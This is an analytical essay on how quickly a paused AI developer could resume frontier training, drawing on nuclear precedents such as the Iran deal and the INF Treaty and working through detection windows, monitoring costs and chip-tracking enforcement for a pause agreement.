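Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The two countries began a wider war on 28 February 2026. Just before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency said it could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched stockpile. It had also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops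 since February 2021, so it could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

Before June 2025, American intelligence estimated that Iran could make the material and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards the estimate rose to nine months to a year, and the 2026 war had not changed it by May, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. These estimates include building the weapon, so they are not comparable with the 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they seem to have added only about six months, probably because the uranium survived. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which may have set the program back in ways that are harder to measure.

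By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that a preliminary agreement in June 2026 called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. The US and Iran were still negotiating in November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

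Inspectors could still measure Iran's enriched uranium stock while its breakout time fell from a year to under two weeks, so outsiders could track the decline. Since June 2025, any estimate has had to start from old measurements. Someone designing an AI pause around a calculated breakout time would face the same problem if monitoring ended before the pause did.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

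The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. But the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and the United States kept building and firing sea-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles.

In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. Pentagon officials said in March that they would test a missile once the treaty had ended, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States fired a missile from a ground launcher on San Nicolas Island, California, and hit a target more than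 500 kilometers away, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019).

Dahlgren (2019) notes in *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* that the missile was a Tomahawk fired from a Mk-41, a launcher that the Navy uses on its ships. Engineers only had to put existing equipment on land, and since 2017 the Pentagon had been doing research that the treaty permitted. The test came sixteen days after the legal ban ended, but the preparation had taken much longer. The Army did not receive its first battery of ground launchers for the Tomahawk until December 2022, more than three years after the test.

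President Putin responded within a week by ordering the Russian military to prepare a matching measure. Russia had pledged not to deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did, but it dropped that pledge in August 2025.

The treaty had allowed a related activity that kept the banned one easy to resume. Similarly, an AI developer that stops training new models but still serves its existing ones to customers keeps its data centers running and its engineers in practice.

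### What separated the restraints that lasted

| Restraint | How long it held | Public notice before the first breach or restart | First resumed activity | Later capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, Soviet Union | Almost 3 years | 2 days | First test about 7.5 weeks after Khrushchev told the scientists | Bomb of about 50 megatons 2 months after the first test |
| Test moratorium, United States | Almost 3 years | 10 days | Underground test 10 days after the order | Atmospheric tests after 7.5 months |
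| Yongbyon freeze | 8 years | 11 weeks | Reactor running 11 weeks after the announcement | Bomb test after almost 4 years |
| Yongbyon disablement | About 17 months for reprocessing, 6 years for the reactor | Days for reprocessing, 5 months for the reactor | Reprocessing within 11 days of the inspectors' expulsion, by North Korea's account | Enrichment plant by 2010, by another route |
| Iran deal | 3.5 years from taking effect | About 8 weeks | Stock over the limit in July 2019 | Breakout time under 4 months by February 2020 |
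| INF Treaty, United States | 31 years | 6 months | Missile test 16 days after the treaty ended | First Army battery after more than 3 years |

North Korea and Iran each halted work in exchange for benefits that the other side could withdraw, and neither halt lasted long after those benefits ended. North Korea could have restarted its reactor at any time in the eight years after 1994, and did so shortly after the oil stopped. Iran had its spare centrifuges from the beginning, but exceeded the limits only after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. The moratorium involved no such exchange, and the military reasons for testing grew the longer it went on. In none of these cases does a short restart time explain when the restraint ended.

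The INF Treaty held far longer than the others, perhaps because it was ratified, required both sides to destroy their missiles, and had inspectors checking compliance for 13 years. It may also have helped that the United States gave up relatively little, since it could put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. With only one such case, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

Ease of resuming may still have mattered to some decisions. Khrushchev could surprise the United States because his scientists needed only weeks to resume. If they had needed two years, American intelligence would have had more time to notice and Kennedy more time to prepare, so a surprise would have been less useful. The Soviet case supports the worry about easily reversed pauses better than the Iranian case does, because Iran announced its steps and the danger grew over months.

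These cases cannot show how often suspended programs resume, because only programs that resumed were included. They probably also make restarts look faster than they usually are, since a quick restart attracts more attention than a slow or failed one. Estimating a rate would require a list of suspended programs chosen regardless of outcome, including those that never restarted and scientific pauses such as the moratoria in biology.

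## Estimating how fast a paused AI developer could resume

Analysts can estimate the time to train an AI model the same way they estimate Iran's breakout time, by dividing the work required by the rate at which it can be done. For AI, the work is measured in arithmetic operations instead of separative work. This method is reliable when a developer repeats a training run of known size. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to reach a capability that no model has, so analysts have to extrapolate from recent progress, which is much less reliable.

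The estimate takes five steps:

1. Name the capability that the pause is meant to prevent.
2. List what the developer keeps: compute, weights and checkpoints, data, code and staff.
3. Estimate the restart time.
4. Add time for training, for post-training (the reinforcement learning and other tuning that follow the main run) and for testing.
5. State how uncertain the total is and which figure contributes most to the uncertainty.

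### What the pause forbids and what the developer keeps

The endpoint of the estimate should be a capability, such as carrying out AI research without supervision. The size of the training run is a poor guide to ability, though it is easier to write into an agreement. After pretraining, the main training run on text, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3. Yet o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, so a pause that capped pretraining could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

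The list of assets must include the developer's unreleased models. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three internal models. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An outsider who assumed the developer would resume from the public model would therefore overestimate the breakout time.

An estimate should also account for whether the developer owns the chips it uses. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that some developers mainly rent from cloud companies, and that Anthropic rents part of its capacity from Google. A developer that rents its chips would keep them through a pause only if it kept its lease.

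### The training-time calculation

Training time is the total number of operations divided by the rate at which the chips perform them:

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*)

*C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the most FLOP each chip can do in a second, and *u* is utilization, the share of that maximum the run achieves. Utilization is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

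A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, if each chip is capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilization. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish in 2.5 million seconds. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days.

10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the compute needed to train a leading model in 2026, though it may be high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes post-training, as LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold at which regulation applies to large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*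 (2026). The same 100,000 chips would finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in three days.

Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that the largest Claude models may well be exceptions, with training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next, bigger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. On 100,000 chips, those runs would last 87 days and 14 months, respectively.

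The size of the run is the main source of uncertainty. Varying utilization between 30 and 50 percent only shifts the 29-day estimate to between 23 and 39 days. Chip speed can also cause errors because it depends on the number format. Nesov notes that older chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. An analyst who combines a FLOP count in one format with a chip speed in the other could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

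### When the developer keeps everything

Two weeks is a cautious allowance for fixing whatever caused the pause and reloading a checkpoint. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training eleven days after its September halt, including the time spent on repairs. If the pause interrupted the example run halfway, the run would finish about a month after the decision to resume, or six weeks after if the developer had to restart it from scratch, as OpenAI did with one run.

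The formula is less useful for the next stage, post-training. During reinforcement learning the model has to attempt a task before the software can score it, so a task that takes hours causes a delay that extra chips cannot remove. Anthropic's release dates give a rough idea of how long post-training takes. The company released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, and pretraining barely changed between them, according to 机器之心's figures. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from about two months of further work, though some of that work may have begun before June.

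A paused developer could produce a new model of a familiar kind in about three and a half months: two weeks to restart, 29 days of training and two months of post-training. Safety testing for a public release would add perhaps another month. A developer that wanted the model only for its own research could skip most of that testing, so estimates of how fast a rival could resume should leave it out.

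### When the developer has given up compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers slow down by moving chips from research to serving customers. In their example, the share of compute spent on making models more capable falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and customers receive 51 percent. The developer could reverse this in days by changing which jobs the chips run, but it would have to turn away paying customers. If it kept serving them and trained on only the 20 percent, the 29-day training run would take about 95 days.

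A developer that had sold its chips or ended its leases would have to rent, buy or build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical waits:

| Way of getting compute | Spending | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
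| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |

The example run uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. By Epoch's estimate, a developer could not rent that much compute without a wait. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A developer with money could therefore rent a large cluster again if the owners were willing and had no better customer. With only 10,000 chips, the training alone would take more than nine months.

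Construction takes longer and varies widely. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to date when work starts, when a site first has power and when it reaches one gigawatt. The whole process takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch data in which the quickest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months and the quickest frontier facility so far took about four months.

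Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, after hearing that the job would take 24 months, according to the investment firm BOND. This was possible partly because xAI used a former appliance factory instead of starting from empty land. For ordinary American projects, Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports 18 to 24 months for the building and an average wait of four years for electricity. A developer that sells its chips but keeps a building with power has therefore given up much less than one that sells the site. Epoch assumes 150 days between finishing a roof and starting operation, which suggests that refitting an empty hall would take around five months.

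### When the developer has deleted its best weights

A developer that deletes its frontier model but keeps everything else has to repeat the training. Under the same assumptions, this again takes three and a half months and only returns the developer to where it stopped.

The second attempt should need less compute than the first, because methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, repeating the training of a three-month-old model would take a little over a third less compute, which cuts the 29 days to about 18. For a year-old model, it would take about five days. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, puts the fall closer to sixtyfold a year. A commenter objected that this figure depends on models such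 as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A leading developer's own models probably have less waste to remove, so the lower estimate is safer here.

Faster pretraining does not shorten the two months of post-training, which is now the longest part. If the developer kept its training tasks, scoring software and notes on what failed, it could repeat its earlier choices without searching for them again. The gap between Chinese and American models offers a loose check on the total. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and a Chinese developer has to reach the American level without the American code. A developer that still has its own code should need less time than that.

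### When key staff have left

Weapons programs lost years when experienced people left, as the United States found when it tried to make Fogbank again. AI developers can now partly replace such people with agents, which are AI systems that write code, run experiments and check the results with little supervision. How much of the lost skill agents can replace depends on which people left.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research means deciding what to try. Restarting a halted run is mostly engineering, and AI agents do some of it well. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks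 that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents do worse on longer tasks, though they are improving quickly. OpenAI estimated their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours at 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35 percent, up from 13. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that on tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. Someone still has to recognize the failures, and a developer that had lost its experts might have no one who could.

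People also still choose the direction of research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If those people left, the AI agents could probably continue a known process, but they would be less able to choose the next one.

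Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that agents speed up the whole research effort. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

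An earlier assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated the overall gain at only 15 to 20 percent, even though engineers worked 1.6 times as fast, because progress also depends on research decisions and on compute for experiments. Both estimates describe agents working alongside a full staff, so neither measures how a developer would do if its staff had left. No leading developer has yet tried to work without its staff.

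xAI gives a rough upper limit, since it had to assemble a team as well as build a data center. The company announced itself in July 2023 and released Grok 3, which came close to the best models of its day, in February 2025, about 19 months later. A developer that had lost its senior researchers but kept its code, models and chips should need less time than that, especially with agents that xAI did not have.

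AI agents have therefore changed the comparison with weapons know-how over the past few years. The Fogbank workers took their skill with them when they retired, whereas an agent's skill is in its weights, which a developer can store and copy and which don't degrade during a pause. Even a developer with no models of its own could pay to use a competitor's agents. Losing engineers would therefore slow an AI developer less than we would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about weapons designers, although judgment about what to try next may still be tacit knowledge in their sense.

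The reliance on agents creates other weak points. Agents need compute, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A developer that had given up its chips could not count on agents to replace its staff cheaply. Deleting a frontier model would also remove some of the labor used to build it. If METR's guess is right and Anthropic had no AI help, its speed would fall from twice the old rate to 1.2 times, and work that now takes six months would take ten. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models and competitors' models would remain.

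The table collects the estimates. It assumes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips and leaves out testing.

| What has changed | Time to get work going again | Time to a finished model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Minutes to 2 weeks | About 3.5 months for a new model | Size of the run |
| Compute reassigned | Days to 2 weeks | About 3.5 months for a new model | Willingness to turn customers away |
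| Compute sold | About 6 months to buy chips, 1 to 3 years to build | About 9 months to over 3 years for a new model | Whether anyone will rent out a large cluster |
| Frontier weights deleted | Minutes to 2 weeks | About 3.5 months to regain the old level, perhaps less | Gains in efficiency; quality of records |
| Key staff gone | Days to weeks, if some engineers or capable agents remain | More than 3.5 months, probably under 19 | How well agents work without experts |

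### Reaching a level nobody has reached

The claim that an AI developer can resume "within weeks" is correct for a halted run. It also holds for a new pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the developer has about 100,000 chips. It does not generally hold for breakout, because a finished run may not produce the forbidden capability.

The exception is a run that would have crossed the line if completed. A developer that halted such a run in its last days might be only weeks from breakout. Kaplan notes that researchers can forecast a model's strength from pretraining results, so the developer may know that the run would have crossed the line when outsiders do not.

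In other cases the best available method is to divide the remaining gap by the recent rate of progress. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points on its index between August and November 2026, or about 3.5 a month. Its public models gained 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, or about 2.4 a month. At these rates, if the forbidden capability were ten points above the best internal model, the developer would need roughly three to four months after resuming work. It would need five to seven months without any AI help, based on METR's guess.

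These figures are based on only a few models, and nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability. One good idea could shorten the time, and a failed training run could add months. The estimates also assume that research stopped during the pause. If it continued, the remaining gap would be smaller when training resumed, much as Soviet weapons designers had new ideas ready when nuclear testing resumed in 1961.

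A paused developer can estimate how fast it could resume better than its rivals can. METR had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and still reported wide uncertainty about the company's speed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that publishing it could speed up other developers.

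## Checking that a restart would be caught in time

A rival cannot expect to know a paused developer's breakout time precisely, but it can still ask whether it would notice a restart early enough to do something about it. It would if

*D* + *ℓ* < *T*

The detection delay *D* runs from the decision to break the pause until the other side discovers the work. The response delay *ℓ* runs from the discovery until the response takes effect. *T* is the breakout time.

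If a developer has a breakout time of 6.5 months and inspectors visit every three months, restarted work could go unseen for up to three months. Confirming the finding might take another month, and governments might need two more to agree on a response and carry it out. The total would be six months, about two weeks less than the breakout time. With visits every four months, the total would be seven months, and the response would come too late.

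The response delay is easy to underestimate. A rival developer could reload a checkpoint within minutes, but its government would first have to decide that the evidence of a restart was good enough. The delay also depends on what counts as a response. In 1961, for example, the United States needed ten days for an underground test but more than seven months for an atmospheric one.

### Timeliness goals in nuclear inspections

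The IAEA sets its inspection schedules by a similar comparison. It starts from conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the workshops, tested the process and made all the other components. The IAEA's 2001 glossary of inspection terms pairs these times with goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a bomb's worth of material is missing:

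| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of the same materials | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA can relax these goals in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. It now designs a separate approach for each country, based on the ways that country could obtain bomb material, according to its 2022 glossary.

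An AI agreement could likewise require the most frequent inspections where a restart would be quickest. A developer that halted a training run days before it finished might need constant monitoring, while one that had sold its chips might need only a yearly visit.

The nuclear detection goals fail the test, however, because each is at least as long as the corresponding conversion time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimate of seven to ten days for converting metal. Cochran estimates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and is puzzled that the detection goal is a month. Even perfect detection would leave too little time for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff must report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council.

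A designer should therefore subtract the response delay from the breakout time and set an inspection interval that fits within what remains. If nothing remains, more frequent visits won't help, and the parties have to lengthen the breakout time, as the Iran deal did by limiting uranium and centrifuges.

Inspectors also have to keep to the schedule. Cochran writes that inspections fell short of the goals because resources were scarce and member states resisted. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, complains that the agency's annual report for 2015 no longer gave information on whether inspectors had met the goals.

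### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan applies the test to two countries that pause together, one ahead of the other. In this model, the danger if the follower cheats is that it catches up with the leader's frozen capability, so its catch-up time replaces breakout time.

The raw lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is longer than this because the follower benefits less from the leader's ideas as the gap closes.

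With constant speeds, and a follower that was keeping pace before the halt, the ratio of the two durations is

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* = *δG*₀/*a* is the speed at which the leader's ideas move the follower forward, divided by the speed of the follower's own research, both measured at the halt. A follower that relies only on its own research has a ratio of 1. In Gan's example, with a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, *u* is about 3.9. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31 percent.

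These figures imply that the follower gets about 80 percent of its initial progress from the leader, a share that nobody has measured. If the lead were eight months instead of six, the share would be 58 percent.

A leader might also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's calibration takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But at that pace the gap shrinks almost to nothing and the leader has no time left to respond, so it fails the test even though it is still ahead.

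### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In a joint pause the gap stays fixed, but the follower's catch-up time falls as chips accumulate, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Gan assumes that compute quadruples each year and that this only doubles the speed of the follower's own research. The catch-up time falls by less than half each year because the follower also uses ideas that spread from the leader, which don't depend on the follower's chips.

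An inspection standard that works at the start of a pause can fail later. Suppose the follower begins a secret advance in month 12 of a 24-month pause and the leader finds out ten months later. Ten months would have been soon enough at the start, when the follower needed 12 months to catch up, but by month 12 it needs only 8.61. The parties could tighten the standard as the pause goes on, or end the pause earlier. A scheduled end also limits the danger, because the leader restarts on that date whether or not it has detected anything.

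### How much monitoring two countries would pay for

Gan also uses a game to work out how much monitoring would deter cheating, and whether both countries would pay for it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, they each pay their share of the cost and then decide whether to pause or secretly advance.

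Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side wins outright. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, while pausing subtracts 0.2. These assumptions produce the payoffs in Gan's numerical example. A joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating while the rival stays paused is worth 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts because a race is better for it than waiting, and the cheater gets only 1.0.

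Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce while a violation was going on, and *w* the response window. The chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of *m*, that limits monitoring to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. This is enough only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can respond immediately, the follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9 of the pause. Until then cooperation is "supportable", meaning that both countries could rationally agree to the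 pause and keep to it. They could also rationally race, because each does best to advance if it expects the other to.

In this game, deterrence requires much less than reliable detection. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters would catch only 32 percent of secret advances in time. That is enough because a 32 percent chance of falling back to a payoff of 1.0 cancels the attraction of a payoff of 3.2. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, they would catch only 49 percent. A government that cares more about preventing a breakout than about making it unprofitable would need to catch far more, and in this example it could not persuade its rival to share the cost.

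The date of 18.9 months is illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without data on what governments value, and modest changes move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
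| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, under verification | 25.5 |

In a separate simulation, Gan estimates the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause. If these figures replace the assumed 40 and 10 percent, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, and cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

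It is also unclear whether being overtaken for a while would matter. In Gan's own calibration, if the leader waited the full 36 months and the follower cheated from the first day, the follower would pass the leader's frozen level but still lose the race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, makes a related point about requiring the US and China to declare large training runs. Exchanging these declarations is plausibly worthwhile if neither side expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly, though the magazine allows that a large enough lead might be decisive.

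The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date. In every variant that starts with a window, the window is shorter after two years if compute keeps growing. Freezing the number of chips as part of the pause would remove this cause of the shrinkage.

### How better methods shorten breakout time

Even with a fixed number of chips, breakout time falls as methods improve, because a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. If training takes up the whole breakout time, then after *t* years

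*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / *g*ᵗ

where *T*₀ is the breakout time at the start and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. The sixfold gain below is the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the twofold gain is an assumed slower rate.

| Yearly gain | At the start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Sixfold | 12 months | 4.9 months | 2 months | 10 days |

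If detection and response together take three months, the pause passes the test for two years at the twofold rate but for only about nine months at the sixfold rate.

Breakout time would probably fall more slowly than this, because some steps don't depend on the number of operations. If restarting and post-training take two and a half of the 12 months and don't get any faster, a year of sixfold gains would shrink the other nine and a half months to 1.6. The total would be about four months, which is still a third of the original margin.

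A pause would slow the gains, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so a halt to large training runs would remove some of the evidence they use. Small experiments and work on making existing models cheaper to serve would continue, and coding agents could keep looking for improvements. For the rate to fall from sixfold to twofold a year, research on methods would have to slow to about 39 percent of its present pace, so a year's progress at today's pace would take 31 months. A pause that stopped only the largest runs might not slow research that much.

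A ban on efficiency research would slow the gains further, though it would be harder to check than a ban on large runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) leaves the effect of such bans to future research. Until someone measures that effect, a designer would be safer planning for the sixfold rate.

### Setting the permitted level by breakout time

A proposal posted on the online forum LessWrong in September 2026 turns the test into a rule for choosing what a pause should allow. Its author argues that a harmless model can still be too close to a dangerous one. The author therefore wants the parties to set the permitted level so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities from there. The author counts AI that improves itself without human help and AI that can enable attacks with biological weapons as dangerous. The rule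 is based on the Iran deal, which had a one-year margin.

The long target allows for error. If the true breakout time is a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate still leaves a year, while a one-year estimate leaves four months. The parties could also trade one limit against another. For example, a pause that permits a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. If a more efficient method leaked, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level and order developers to delete their best models.

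AI development and uranium enrichment both go fastest in the last stretch, which is a good reason to set the limit well below the danger point. The author sees a difference between them, in that progress on AI speeds up further progress whereas each kilogram of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce. This understates the similarity, because each step up in enrichment takes less work than the one before, as Iran's 60 percent stock showed.

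Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how far a current model is from one that can improve itself. Honest experts could give estimates that differ by years, and so could governments with opposite interests in the answer.

The target may also be impossible to meet without large cuts. The author thinks self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so a margin of two to three years would require developers to give up some of their current capabilities. The author's instinct is to delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But a developer that kept its chips, data and staff could retrain a deleted model in about three and a half months. Deletion also can't set anyone back further than the best models with public weights, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leaders.

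Most of the extra time would have to come from reducing the number of chips. If training time determines breakout time, lengthening breakout from one year to three means giving up two-thirds of the chips. If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, it means giving up eight-ninths. To keep the margin constant as efficiency improves sixfold a year, the authority would have to cut the permitted number of chips each year to a sixth of the previous year's number. Developers and governments that accepted the first cut might well refuse the next.

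Basing limits on breakout time still seems sound. A fixed FLOP limit becomes looser every year even if no one changes it, and scheduled reviews of breakout time would at least force the parties to notice. They could set the limits in chips and training operations, which can be measured, and revise them as estimates of breakout time improve.

### What inspectors could detect

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing forbidden work at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous training eventually needs far less compute. Inspectors at a known site can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, have the power cut. New chips are traceable because few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make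 the fast memory that AI chips need.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. They judge that outsiders can detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) or more, mainly by satellite. In the study behind this figure, an automated classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

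The figure comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

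In a shorter summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Whether it needs that many depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips would take about eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, 290 days for 10²⁶ and three days for 10²⁴. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

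Satellite detection therefore helps greatly in enforcing the highest of these limits but does little for the lowest, whose enforcement would depend on knowing where the chips are. Satellite detection becomes less useful each year as better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. After one year of sixfold gains, a developer could match the ability of today's 10²⁶ run on the same 10,000 chips in about 48 days.

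The search for undeclared chips matters most when an agreement begins. If the parties track every new chip from then on, the undeclared stock cannot grow, and each old chip they find reduces it. Good chip records at the start of a pause would reduce the searching needed later. If the pause started in a hurry, the parties might never establish how many chips each side had.

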